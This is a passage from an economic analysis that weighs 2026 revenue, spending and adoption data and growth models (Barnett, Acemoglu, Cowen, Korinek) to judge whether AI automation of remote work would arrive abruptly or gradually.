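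Office and administrative work, the category closest to the invoice clerk's job, had an even flatter curve than the average, with a slope of −0.14 and 64% of answers acceptable. This suggests that AI would become able to do her job gradually. But the models in the survey only had to write an answer. An agent doing her job also has to look up the right balance, notice the dispute, send the reminder and update the ledger, and an early mistake spoils everything after it. That is more like METR's software tasks than like writing a memo, so agents could become usable for such jobs more abruptly than the survey suggests.

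## What revenue and adoption show so far

AI companies' revenue grew rapidly in 2026, but it had been growing almost as fast before. At the end of October, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about nine times its level at the end of 2025, compared with the roughly seven times its earlier trend would have produced. OpenAI's revenue stayed close to its own trend. Nobody yet sells a drop-in remote worker, so these figures can't refute Aschenbrenner's conclusion. They do show how much intermediate models earn, which a later jump would have to exceed.

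### Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic published its accounts in the autumn of 2026 because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports from the filing that third-quarter revenue rose from $1.382 billion in 2025 to $16.956 billion in 2026, slightly more than twelvefold. Some press reports, such as *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026), use an earlier figure of $16.8 billion that the company gave investors in October.

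A longer series requires run-rate revenue, which scales revenue from a recent short period up to a year. Anthropic multiplies its usage fees for the latest 28 days by 13 and its monthly subscription fees by 12, then adds the two. Its run-rate revenue was about $81 billion on October 31, roughly $10 billion more than a month earlier. Anthropic did not earn that amount over a year. Its revenue for all of 2025 was just under $4.6 billion, and even four times its third-quarter revenue would be only $68 billion.

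| Date | Run-rate revenue | If it had grown tenfold every year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2024 | $0.09 billion | $0.09 billion |
| End of 2024 | $1 billion | $0.9 billion |
| July 2025 | $4 billion | $3 billion |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | $9 billion |
| Early April 2026 | $30 billion | $16 billion |
| Late May 2026 | $47 billion | $23 billion |
| End of July 2026 | $65 billion | $34 billion |
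| End of September 2026 | $71 billion | $51 billion |
| End of October 2026 | $81 billion | $61 billion |

Most of the figures up to May 2026 come from InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, but the July 2025 figure comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. The July 2026 figure comes from SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026), and the last two come from Ehsan. The right-hand column extends the $9 billion at the end of 2025 backward and forward at tenfold growth a year, which is close to the average for 2024 and 2025.

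At the earlier rate of tenfold a year, revenue would have grown 6.8-fold in the first ten months of 2026 (10^(10/12)). It grew ninefold, which would have taken about eleven and a half months at that rate. A jump of three years' progress in one would have required growth of more than 300-fold in those ten months, to nearly $3 trillion. Arguably no company already growing tenfold a year could pass that test, but even doubling the earlier rate of progress would have required a run rate of about $420 billion.

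The closest thing to a jump came in early 2026, when Anthropic's revenue run rate more than tripled in about three months. At that pace, it would have grown more than 100-fold in a year, or two years of progress in one. Dario Amodei told CNBC that the business grew "80-fold" in the first quarter, but he must have meant an annualized rate, since the run rate grew far less than that during the quarter.

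The surge didn't last. *Anthropic ARR 650亿引多方解读分歧，机构称增速放缓论据不足*, a commentary by 北向牧風 on a Chinese financial news site, reports that Anthropic's monthly growth peaked at 64% in March and had fallen to 12% by July. Tenfold annual growth requires about 21% a month. The run rate was still almost twice what that trend predicted at the end of July, and about a third higher than predicted at the end of October. If the run rate then stayed flat, the trend would catch up in mid-December.

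The trend rests on few early figures, some of them uncertain. Before Anthropic published its July figure, outside trackers put the run rate at $70 billion to $80 billion instead of $65 billion. Another Chinese report, 赵's *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好*, cites an estimate of $10.8 billion for the end of 2025, which would reduce the growth since then to 7.5-fold. These errors are far too small to turn the 2026 figures into a jump.

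### OpenAI and the combined total

OpenAI hasn't published accounts, so its figures come mostly from people who have seen what it tells investors. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, up nearly 50% from the second quarter and nearly triple that of a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

OpenAI's annualised revenue roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. In January 2026 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave the figures as $2 billion for 2023, $6 billion for 2024 and more than $20 billion for 2025. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the figure was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, the same as two months earlier, and that the company's results for the quarter were running nearly 20% below its internal projections. Revenue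 was therefore slightly ahead of the threefold trend at the end of September and slightly behind it by the end of November.

| | Growth per year in 2024 and 2025 | Growth in 2026 | Growth at the earlier rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 10-fold | 9-fold in ten months | 6.8-fold |
| OpenAI | 3.2-fold | 2.5-fold in eleven months | 2.9-fold |
| Both together | 3.7-fold | 4.5-fold in ten months | 3.0-fold |

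The combined total for Anthropic and OpenAI, about $131 billion at the end of October, is further above its trend than either company is above its own. It grew as much in ten months as the trend predicted for nearly 14. But more than half of the excess arises because Anthropic, which is growing faster, now makes up more of the total. If Anthropic had kept growing tenfold a year and OpenAI 3.2-fold, the total would have reached about $113 billion, compared with $87 billion on the combined trend.

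Adding the two companies' revenues also combines figures calculated in different ways. According to a Goldman Sachs explanation quoted by 赵, Anthropic counts everything customers spend on its models through cloud companies as revenue and records the cloud companies' share as a cost, while OpenAI counts only its own share. This affects the size of the total more than its growth.

Reported run rates can also be wrong. *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that in October the Financial Times cut its estimate of OpenAI's run rate from about $68 billion to $50 billion and blamed a miscalculation. Anyone who checked in September whether revenue had jumped would have used a figure more than a third too high.

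Revenue could also have stayed near its trend while customers gained much more, if AI had suddenly become cheaper. Prices did fall a lot, but they had been falling for years. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises a study of five benchmarks which found that the cost of a given level of performance had fallen about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023. Multiplying that rate by Anthropic's revenue growth implies that the amount of AI its customers bought grew roughly 130-fold a year in 2024 and 2025, and at a pace of about 180-fold a year in 2026. This is a very rough measure of quantity and a worse one of value, but it doesn't suggest that there was a jump in value in 2026 that went to customers instead of the companies.

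### Programmers first, then customer support

Most of the growth came from businesses, and most of that came from programming. InterCapital estimates that businesses account for about 85% of Anthropic's revenue. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) attributes the rise from $9 billion to $47 billion mainly to adoption by companies and to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

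OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, reports that business customers provided more than half of its third-quarter revenue, helped by coding agents and a product called ChatGPT Work. GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026) reports that revenue from businesses doubled in that quarter. If both are right, businesses accounted for roughly three quarters of OpenAI's revenue growth between the second and third quarters.

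Agents bring in far more money per user than chat. Among staff whose employers subscribe to Claude, those who didn't use Claude Code averaged less than $75 a month in spending, according to SaaStr's reading of the filing. The heaviest 5% of Claude Code users spent about $1,500, roughly 20 times as much. Asking a chatbot for a polite reminder uses a few hundred tokens, while an agent working through a large program uses far more because it rereads and rewrites files for hours.

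The most detailed evidence on what firms buy comes from Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software to more than 85,000 American businesses. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's economist Kharazian (2026), reports that engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October 2026. Customer support's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Total spending changed much less over those months, so support teams must have increased their AI spending more than tenfold.

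That rise looks like a small jump in one kind of work. Kharazian thinks the money may be going on customer service chatbots, and a few large firms could have produced much of the increase. Still, programming surged in the spring and support in the summer and autumn, as one would expect if jobs become worth handing to AI at different times. Neither surge moved the total off its trend.

### More customers or more use by each?

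New customers and heavier use by existing ones both contributed to revenue growth, but heavier use seems to have mattered more. Ehsan reports that the number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic rose from about 950 to 11,900 in a year, a 12.5-fold increase almost exactly in line with revenue. But this group also includes existing customers who increased their spending, such as a firm that went from $50,000 to $500,000. About 250 customers had spent at least $10 million each, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

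Ramp's data is consistent with this. The share of its customers paying for any AI rose by only a percentage point in October, to 56.8%, and Kharazian reports that 1% of firms account for 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses on Ramp. A typical firm in that top 1% spends $10,200 per employee per month, while the median firm spends $16.32, less than the price of a single ChatGPT subscription.

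A firm that spends $10,200 a month per employee on AI spends about $122,000 a year on each, roughly what it might pay a second person. Most of these firms are technology, finance and technical services companies backed by venture capital. Ramp's figure includes rented chips, and a start-up that sells its own AI product will buy many tokens on its customers' behalf, so the spending doesn't show that AI has doubled a firm's workforce. The ordinary firm has bought little so far. At the median rate, the wholesaler with 20 staff would spend about $330 a month.

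Aschenbrenner could see this as the backlog expected under premise 2, with capable models on sale and most firms hardly using them. Patel could equally see models that are worth a lot to programmers and not yet worth much to anyone else. Spending figures alone can't show which interpretation is right, but they suggest that firms increase their use gradually. A later analysis, *Addressing myths on business AI spend* (Kharazian, 2026), finds that a typical firm's AI spending grows by about 24% a month in its first year, slowing to 6.8% a month by the eighteenth month. A firm that started at $100 a month would be spending about $1,270 a month after a year. If firms were filling vacancies with AI workers, their spending would presumably rise in a series of large steps instead.

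### Do the agents work alone?

Agents working by themselves should be as busy on Sunday as on Tuesday. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, checked this with Ramp's data. In the last quarter of 2025, Sunday accounted for 9.8% of the tokens that businesses used in a week, compared with 14.3% if use were spread evenly. By the third quarter of 2026, its share had fallen to 6.3%, about the same as Sunday's share of company card payments. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

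This contradicts SaaStr's account, in which a few hundred companies run agents around the clock and provide most of the AI companies' revenue. It is weaker evidence about office jobs, because an AI clerk at the wholesaler might do most of its work from Monday to Friday, when customers reply and the sales team answers questions. The falling weekend share could also mean that ordinary office staff have joined the programmers who used to dominate, many of whom work at weekends. But agents that could complete weeks-long projects on their own would have no reason to stop on Friday evening, so there can't yet be many of them in Ramp's data.

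### The slowdown after July

Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. It also added fewer dollars, $5.4 billion instead of $6.8 billion. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, worked out the implied monthly figures and concluded that revenue had barely grown between July and September. Several explanations are on offer:

- Lower prices: SaaStr reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5.
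- Summer holidays: people who are away from work don't run agents.
- Better rivals: Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points to OpenAI's Astra, users' dislike of several Claude Opus models, and concerns about how long Anthropic keeps data from users of Fable.
- Saturation: the firms that spend most may have already found most of their good uses.

Price cuts explain only part of the slowdown in Anthropic's revenue growth, and holidays explain even less. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's filing puts the effect of price cuts and discounts at about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. SaaStr calculates that the usual dip around Christmas reduces a quarter's revenue by about 3%, and that Anthropic would have needed 8% more revenue to match the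 dollars it added in the second quarter.

OpenAI sold to many of the same firms over the same summer, also at falling prices, and its revenue rose by nearly half. That favours competition as the main explanation. Anthropic accounted for 83% of the two companies' new run-rate revenue in March but only 46% in July, according to 北向牧風. Anthropic may since have begun adding revenue faster than OpenAI again. Its run rate rose 14% in October while OpenAI's was flat, and in November Ramp's customers spent 5.5% more on Anthropic and 6.2% less on OpenAI. Mowshowitz had expected Anthropic's growth to pick up in the fourth quarter.

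Ramp's figures show its customers spending only 0.5% more on Anthropic in October, when Anthropic's run rate rose 14%. Ramp's customers are disproportionately start-ups and technology firms, so the growth may have come from larger or foreign companies.

Saturation probably explains part of the slowdown among the heaviest users. Spending per employee in Ramp's top 1% fell 13% in August and didn't pass its July level until October. This suggests a limit to how much work engineering teams can usefully give agents, at least until the models improve or other departments start using them too. Spending would also level off after a real jump, once AI had taken over the jobs it could do.

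A shortage of computing power seems to have raised Anthropic's costs more than it limited its sales. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company spent about $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter. The company says this capacity costs significantly more than capacity under long contracts. The spending helped turn an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic also cut its prices, which it would have had little reason to do if a lack of chips had been the main limit on sales. Supply could matter much more later, because agents use more computing than chatbots, and an agent doing a remote worker's job would use it all day.

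### Forecasts and the trillions

AI revenue has grown faster than most forecasters expected. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events in many fields, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies reached $100 billion by July. The public did about as badly as the superforecasters. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

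A large miss by forecasters needn't mean a break in the trend. When revenue grows 3.7-fold a year, the difference between $90 billion and October's $131 billion is only about three and a half months of growth. The superforecasters may have expected growth to slow. Companies also underestimated their own spending on AI. They planned to spend 1.9 times as much as the year before but spent 4.7 times as much, according to figures from the investment firm Menlo Ventures cited in *The AI Agents People Use at Home Are Showing Up at Work* (Lorica, 2026).

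AI's abilities exceeded expectations by more than its revenue did. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September. A test score and a sum of money aren't directly comparable, but this difference is what one would expect if a backlog of unused ability were building up.

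Some investors had expected more. Brad Gerstner, a technology investor quoted by 赵, thought the leading labs needed a combined run rate of $180 billion to $200 billion by the end of the year to justify the market's confidence. With OpenAI's run rate flat in October and November, they were unlikely to reach that total.

Patel sets a much higher standard, arguing that people would spend trillions of dollars a year on models that could really do knowledge workers' jobs, since those workers earn tens of trillions. The two companies' $131 billion is about an eighth of $1 trillion. On their combined trend, they would pass $1 trillion in the spring of 2028 and $10 trillion in early 2030. Growth may well slow long before then, but if it didn't, AI revenue could reach the trillions Patel describes without a jump.

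His standard is also a less reliable test of ability than it looks, because competition can push the price of an AI clerk far below the wage it replaces. With prices falling 13-fold a year, AI companies could replace a great deal of paid work and still earn well under a trillion. Low revenue is good evidence that models can't do most remote jobs only if direct tests show the same thing, as they currently do.

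### How far AI has spread at work

Surveys can show whether AI takes work away from people, which revenue figures don't measure. When Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed American adults in August 2026, one in five said that AI now did work they had once handed to a colleague or contractor. Given the sample size, the true share is probably between 18% and 22%.

That is a more relevant question than whether someone has used a chatbot, because handing a task to AI is like hiring on a small scale. But the survey counts a manager who has stopped asking a colleague for one translation a month the same as one who has stopped using contractors altogether. The answers also describe tasks rather than whole jobs, and the colleague is presumably still employed. Repeating the survey would show whether the share is rising steadily or in steps.

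Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on which firms are counted. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), a FRED Blog post published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that more than half of American businesses paid for AI in September 2026. But the figure appears to come from Ramp, so the share among all American businesses is probably lower. The post describes a leap in adoption after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 and a steady rise since, so any abrupt spread seems to have come with chatbots.

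Personal agents such as Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots may be repeating that pattern. They run on the vendor's computers and keep working after their owner closes the laptop. People bought them to manage family calendars and grocery orders, and some have begun connecting them to their work accounts. Lorica cites monitoring data showing that Muse had accessed company data at 6% of companies on launch day and at 39% within six weeks. Dots reached 18% in two weeks, helped by ChatGPT's existing approval at 85% of companies.

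This is the best evidence so far that an agent can enter a firm with almost no integration work. Employees give it their own access and, in some cases, teach it to use an old web application by showing it how. But they leave much of the integration work undone. Nobody in IT decides what the agent may do, and the firm's records attribute its actions to the employee. One curious employee is also enough to put a company among the 39%.

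Lorica mentions checking for overdue invoices as one of the jobs, so the clerk at the wholesaler could already hand her list to such an agent without asking anyone. She should probably still read the ledger herself, because in a nine-day trial that Lorica cites, four always-on agents had to watch six websites for new items, and none caught much more than half of them.

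## How much output could rise if remote work were automated

Estimates of how much AI could raise output range from about 1% to more than tenfold, partly because some economists ask how much AI tools will save over ten years, while others ask what would happen if AI could do every remote job and were plentiful. The second question is closer to Aschenbrenner's, but it concerns the eventual size of the gain, and even a very large gain could arrive slowly.

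### Barnett's estimate

Matthew Barnett's estimate, published by Epoch AI, starts with how much work AI could do without robots. He had the language model GPT-4o go through the tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and label those that a person could do remotely. It labeled about 34% of the tasks this way.

Few jobs consist entirely of such tasks. Only about 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labelled remote. The economists Dingel and Neiman had earlier found that people could do 37% of US jobs from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. Barnett suspects the studies differ because Dingel and Neiman wanted to know what people could do from home in a pandemic, when employers and customers accept less.

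He then uses a standard formula for how two kinds of work combine to produce output:

Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, R is the number of remote workers (human or AI), N is the number of other workers, and A is the general level of technology. The weight of remote work, α, is 0.34. The parameter ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other.

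If the elasticity is below 1, the scarcer kind of work limits output. A wholesaler with a thousand AI clerks could still ship only what its warehouse staff could load. Barnett compares this case to farming, which became far more productive and shrank to 1% or 2% of the US economy. If the elasticity is above 1, remote work would be more like British textiles in the Industrial Revolution, which grew into a much larger part of the economy as machines made them cheaper.

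His cautious case has an elasticity of 0.5 and can be worked by hand:

1. An elasticity of 0.5 means that ρ is −1. If R, N and Y are all measured relative to today, so that each starts at 1, the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.34/R + 0.66/N).
2. With unlimited AI labour, 0.34/R shrinks to nothing, which leaves Y = N/0.66.
3. AI displaces the 34% of workers who did remote work. Half of them, or 17%, move to other work, so its workforce grows from 66% to 83% of the total, and N becomes 83/66, or 1.26.
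4. Output is 1.26/0.66, or about 1.9 times what it was.

The increase in output depends heavily on how many of the displaced workers find other work. Output would rise 1.5 times if none of them did and 2.3 times if all of them did.

Barnett considers this case too pessimistic. He thinks an elasticity of around 10 is more likely, and that the economy would then grow more than tenfold if the number of remote workers rose by a factor of 100 to 1,000. His formula gives much larger increases. The table keeps his other assumptions and varies the elasticity.

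| Elasticity | Output with 100 times as many remote workers | Output with 1,000 times as many |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 0.5 | 1.9 times | 1.9 times |
| 1 | 5.6 times | 12 times |
| 4 | 26 times | 240 times |
| 10 | 31 times | 300 times |

If the elasticity is below 1, output can rise only to a certain limit, however many AI workers are added. Above 1 there is no such limit, and it makes little difference whether the elasticity is 4 or 10.

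The result also depends on the share of work that AI takes over, especially if the AI is a drop-in worker that takes on whole jobs. Replacing Barnett's 34% with 13%, the share of occupations whose main tasks are all remote, lowers the cautious result from 1.9 times to about 1.2 times. Using Dingel and Neiman's figures for jobs and wages instead raises it to about 2.4 times.

### Was the pandemic a test?

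Barnett bases his high elasticity mainly on 2020, when roughly a third of American workers switched to working from home within weeks. If remote work were a poor substitute for work in person, output should have collapsed. It fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and much of that drop may have been because millions of people stopped working altogether. Fitting the formula to US data since 2008 gives an elasticity of 12.9, though he says to take the exact number "with a huge grain of salt".

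He also looks at how easily employers can substitute between workers with and without higher education, since educated people do more remote work. A review of 682 estimates found that most were between 1 and 3, but that the true figure might be nearer 4 because journals had favoured low estimates. His lower bound of 0.5 comes from studies of how people trade off food against other goods.

A published reply to Barnett disputes both ends of this range. It argues that the 2020 shift to working from home is weak evidence for the upper end, because the work that moved was the easiest to move and government spending propped up output at the same time. It also argues that the true value could be below 0.5, because how shoppers choose between food and furniture has little to do with how firms combine office work and physical work, and some estimates of how easily industries can replace one input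 with another are close to zero.

The reply's more serious objection is that the elasticity may not stay the same as AI labour grows. Suppose a third of all work is already remote, another third is done in person only out of habit, and the last third, such as loading lorries, has to be done on site. In a pandemic the middle third becomes remote, with video calls replacing sales visits, and output barely changes. An economist would conclude that remote work can replace almost any in-person work. But once AI has taken over the first two thirds, adding more AI doesn't help load lorries. If the elasticity between the last third and everything else is 0.5, and half of the displaced workers move into on-site work, output levels off at about six times its original level, however many AI workers there are.

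Barnett acknowledges that the pandemic figures might mean more work can be done remotely than he counted, but replies that the gain would be enormous either way. A sixfold increase would be enormous, but it is far smaller than a 300-fold one, and the pandemic figures can't be used to distinguish between them. Nobody has observed an economy in which one kind of labour multiplied by 100, so the cautious case is a better guide than the optimistic one, even if its figure of 0.5 is little more than a guess.

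### How many AI workers the chips could run

The optimistic figures also require billions of AI workers. The US has some 160 million jobs, so 34% of the work is equivalent to about 54 million full-time workers. A hundred times as many would be 5.4 billion, and a thousand times as many, 54 billion.

Aschenbrenner thought the leading companies might have enough chips by 2027 to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once using the best models. Neither Aschenbrenner nor Barnett calculated the effect on output, but Barnett's formula can give a rough estimate. The table adds the AI workers to the 54 million, on the assumption that no one changes jobs.

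| AI workers added | Rise in output, elasticity 0.5 | Rise in output, elasticity 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 33 million | 15% | 20% |
| 100 million | 28% | 61% |
| 171 million | 35% | 103% |
| 5.4 billion | 51% | about 30-fold |

Chips matter much less in the middle column than in the last. At an elasticity of 0.5, 171 million AI workers add two thirds of the most that AI labour could add without people changing jobs, whereas at an elasticity of 10 they add only a tiny fraction of what billions would.

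These figures are optimistic for the US because they assume it gets all the world's new chips and uses none of them to train models or answer chatbot users. On the other hand, an agent can work 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a clerk.

According to Epoch AI, the same chips could run billions of agents on efficient open models. That would be enough for the lower end of Barnett's range. But even the best models can't yet do most remote jobs, and the efficient ones are weaker. The limit therefore depends on how quickly the cost of running a model good enough for a job falls. If it fell 13-fold a year, as the cost of reaching a given score on several benchmarks has, chips that could run 171 million agents could run more than 2 billion a year later.

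Otherwise the extra capacity has to come from new data centres. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* cites a projection that the buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6% of US GDP a year. That is a larger share of the economy than the railway, highway and telecommunications booms took. A chip shortage could easily delay the largest gains by several years, but it would delay the gains in the cautious case much less.

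### Small savings and slow sectors

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, reached a far lower figure in a 2024 working paper, later published as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025). He uses Hulten's theorem to estimate the gain in productivity, multiplying the share of the economy's work that AI affects by the average cost saving on that work. If AI affected 5% of all work, measured by cost, and made it 20% cheaper, productivity would rise by about 1%.

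Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise GDP by 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*. He based the estimate on existing studies of which tasks AI could help with and how much it saved. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* puts the implied productivity gain at about 0.06% a year and points out that many other academic economists expect immense effects.

Barnett and Acemoglu don't directly contradict each other. The studies available to Acemoglu measured people using AI tools, and his method works best when savings are small. An AI that could do a third of the economy's work would be well outside that range. His figure is a reasonable estimate for a decade in which AI remains a tool that makes some tasks somewhat cheaper, but it can't show that AI will remain one.

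Tyler Cowen, another economist, accepts that AI will become very capable but expects it to change growth only slightly. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) points out that sectors whose productivity grows slowly tend to take up more of the economy over time. Much of GDP already comes from government and organisations that depend on it, and he doubts that they will adopt AI quickly or use it well.

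Other human limits matter more as AI improves. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the US regulator would still have to approve each drug. Cowen also observes that US growth has rarely been far from 2% a year, through wars, booms and many new technologies. He guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to growth. After 30 years, that would make the economy about 16% larger than it would be otherwise, though few people would notice the difference from one year to the next.

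Barnett's formula can account for part of this argument. If half of all remote work is in organisations that won't hand it to AI, the cautious estimate of the rise in output falls from 90% to about 33%. That is still much more than Cowen's extra half a percentage point of growth a year would add within a decade or two, so his forecast also depends on slow adoption in the other half. The steadiness of past growth is some evidence for his view, but every earlier technology needed people to operate it, and a drop-in remote worker would by definition need far fewer.

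In February 2025, Cowen also argued that investors weren't pricing in a rapid transformation. Furman (2026) reports in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that by November 2026, just seven companies that supply the AI buildout accounted for about two fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's launch. Investors expect large profits from building data centres, but that doesn't mean they expect GDP to take off.

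### The size of the gain and its speed

Barnett does not say when output would double. He calculates that the economy would grow by more than 7% a year if the doubling took a decade, and by more than 25% a year if output grew tenfold in that time. Spread over 50 years, a doubling would add only about 1.4 percentage points to annual growth.

An economy that usually grows by 2% a year would fit three years of growth into one if it grew by about 6%. The next table shows how quickly gains of different sizes would have to arrive, on top of the usual 2%, to raise growth to that level.

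| Total gain in output | Longest period over which it could be spread |
| --- | --- |
| 1.6% (Acemoglu's higher figure) | Too small even if it came in a single year |
| 28% (100 million AI workers, elasticity 0.5) | 6 years |
| 90% (Barnett's cautious case) | 16 years |
| Tenfold | About 60 years |

Acemoglu's estimate of the gain is too small for the economy as a whole to jump, however easily firms can take on AI workers. The gain in Barnett's cautious case is large enough to produce a jump even if it takes more than a decade to arrive, though after a few years 6% growth would be the trend rather than a break from it.

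The four premises of the sonic boom argument are almost entirely about how quickly the gains would arrive. An AI clerk that takes five years to install eventually adds as much to output as one that takes a week. Barnett's estimate therefore supports Aschenbrenner on the size of the gains, but gives no reason to think they would come all at once.

### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) calculates the size and speed of the rise in output together. The Anthropic Institute, which shares its name with the developer of Claude, published the paper in September. The paper divides workers into those in cognitive occupations, where AI can take over tasks, and those in other occupations, such as construction, where it can't. Cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office work, employ 62% of American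 workers. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, as in Barnett's cautious case.

Each scenario combines assumptions about how much work AI can affect, how widely people use it and how much it helps:

| Assumptions for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the economy's tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
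| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of that work AI does outright | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The third row is the product of the first two. The paper estimates that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of tasks and people used it for a tenth of those, or 1.4% of all work. For the extreme scenario to happen, that share would have to grow about 21-fold in three and a half years.

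| Results at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
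| Workers' share of national income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios and say that none can yet be ruled out. The modest scenario gives a gain only slightly larger than Acemoglu's, so his view remains possible in their framework two years after he published it. They also asked 10,980 American adults about AI's future abilities and use, and ran each person's answers through the model. The median result was a GDP gain of 8.6%, close to the substantial scenario.

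One year of growth equals more than seven years of ordinary progress in the extreme scenario and just under three in the substantial one. The paper can't test the sonic boom argument, because it assumes that AI's reach and use both follow smooth curves. But it does show that growth can speed up this much without any sudden change in how easy AI is to adopt, provided that AI's abilities, its use and the gain on each task all rise together.

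In the extreme scenario, AI does almost as large a share of the economy's work as in Barnett's estimate, yet GDP rises by a third instead of nearly doubling. One reason is that AI cuts the cost of each task by 55%, whereas unlimited AI labour would make it practically free. Another is that AI needs capital, such as data centres, which takes time to build. If investors respond to higher returns only a third as strongly as the paper assumes, the gain in GDP falls from 32% to 21%, and the average wage is 9% lower than it would be without AI, instead of 10% higher.

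The paper probably understates two possible sources of growth. It leaves out rapid progress in robotics, and it assumes AI research won't improve AI itself beyond the gains already built into each scenario. Automated research raises the general level of technology by only 0.6% in the extreme scenario.

### What the national accounts show

So far, AI has affected US GDP mainly through spending on data centres. The economist Jason Furman estimated the effect with the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumes that about three quarters of this extra spending went on imports, which don't add to US output, so he estimates that GDP was only about 0.3% higher than it would have been without the buildout.

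The stock market boom that came with it made people richer and led them to spend more. Together, the two had raised GDP by about 0.6%. Furman calculates that if both reversed, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the following year, which isn't enough to cause a recession.

The official figures may miss part of the gain from the buildout. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) traces the problem to chips that Nvidia designs in the US but has made abroad and sells there. Suppose Nvidia pays a Taiwanese factory $10,000 to make a chip and sells it for $40,000 to a foreign company, which builds it into a server and sells the server to an American data centre for $50,000. Statisticians record $50,000 of investment and subtract $50,000 of imports, so the net effect on GDP is zero. Yet $30,000 of the price is Nvidia's contribution, which should have counted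 as an American export.

Epoch AI estimates that this made US growth look about 0.3 percentage points too low over the previous year, and that the gap could reach almost two points by the end of 2028 if Nvidia keeps growing at the same pace. Since Furman also subtracts imported equipment at its full price, the buildout may have added roughly twice as much to GDP as he calculates. That addition would still be income from selling chips, so it doesn't show whether the chips have made offices more productive.

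The evidence on that question is thin. Furman sees signs of higher productivity from AI "if you squint", and calls them "debatable and not large". Federal Reserve staff reach much the same conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). US productivity has grown faster in recent years, but most of the improvement began before generative AI had spread. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, so it doesn't cover the models released that autumn. They expect AI's effects on productivity to become large in time.

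In February, Ma (2026) reported in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* that a Stanford expert read the figures differently and saw the US entering the "harvest phase" of the productivity J-curve, when earlier investment in new ways of working starts to bring gains. If so, that would be evidence for gradual integration more than for drop-in workers, which weren't available at the time.

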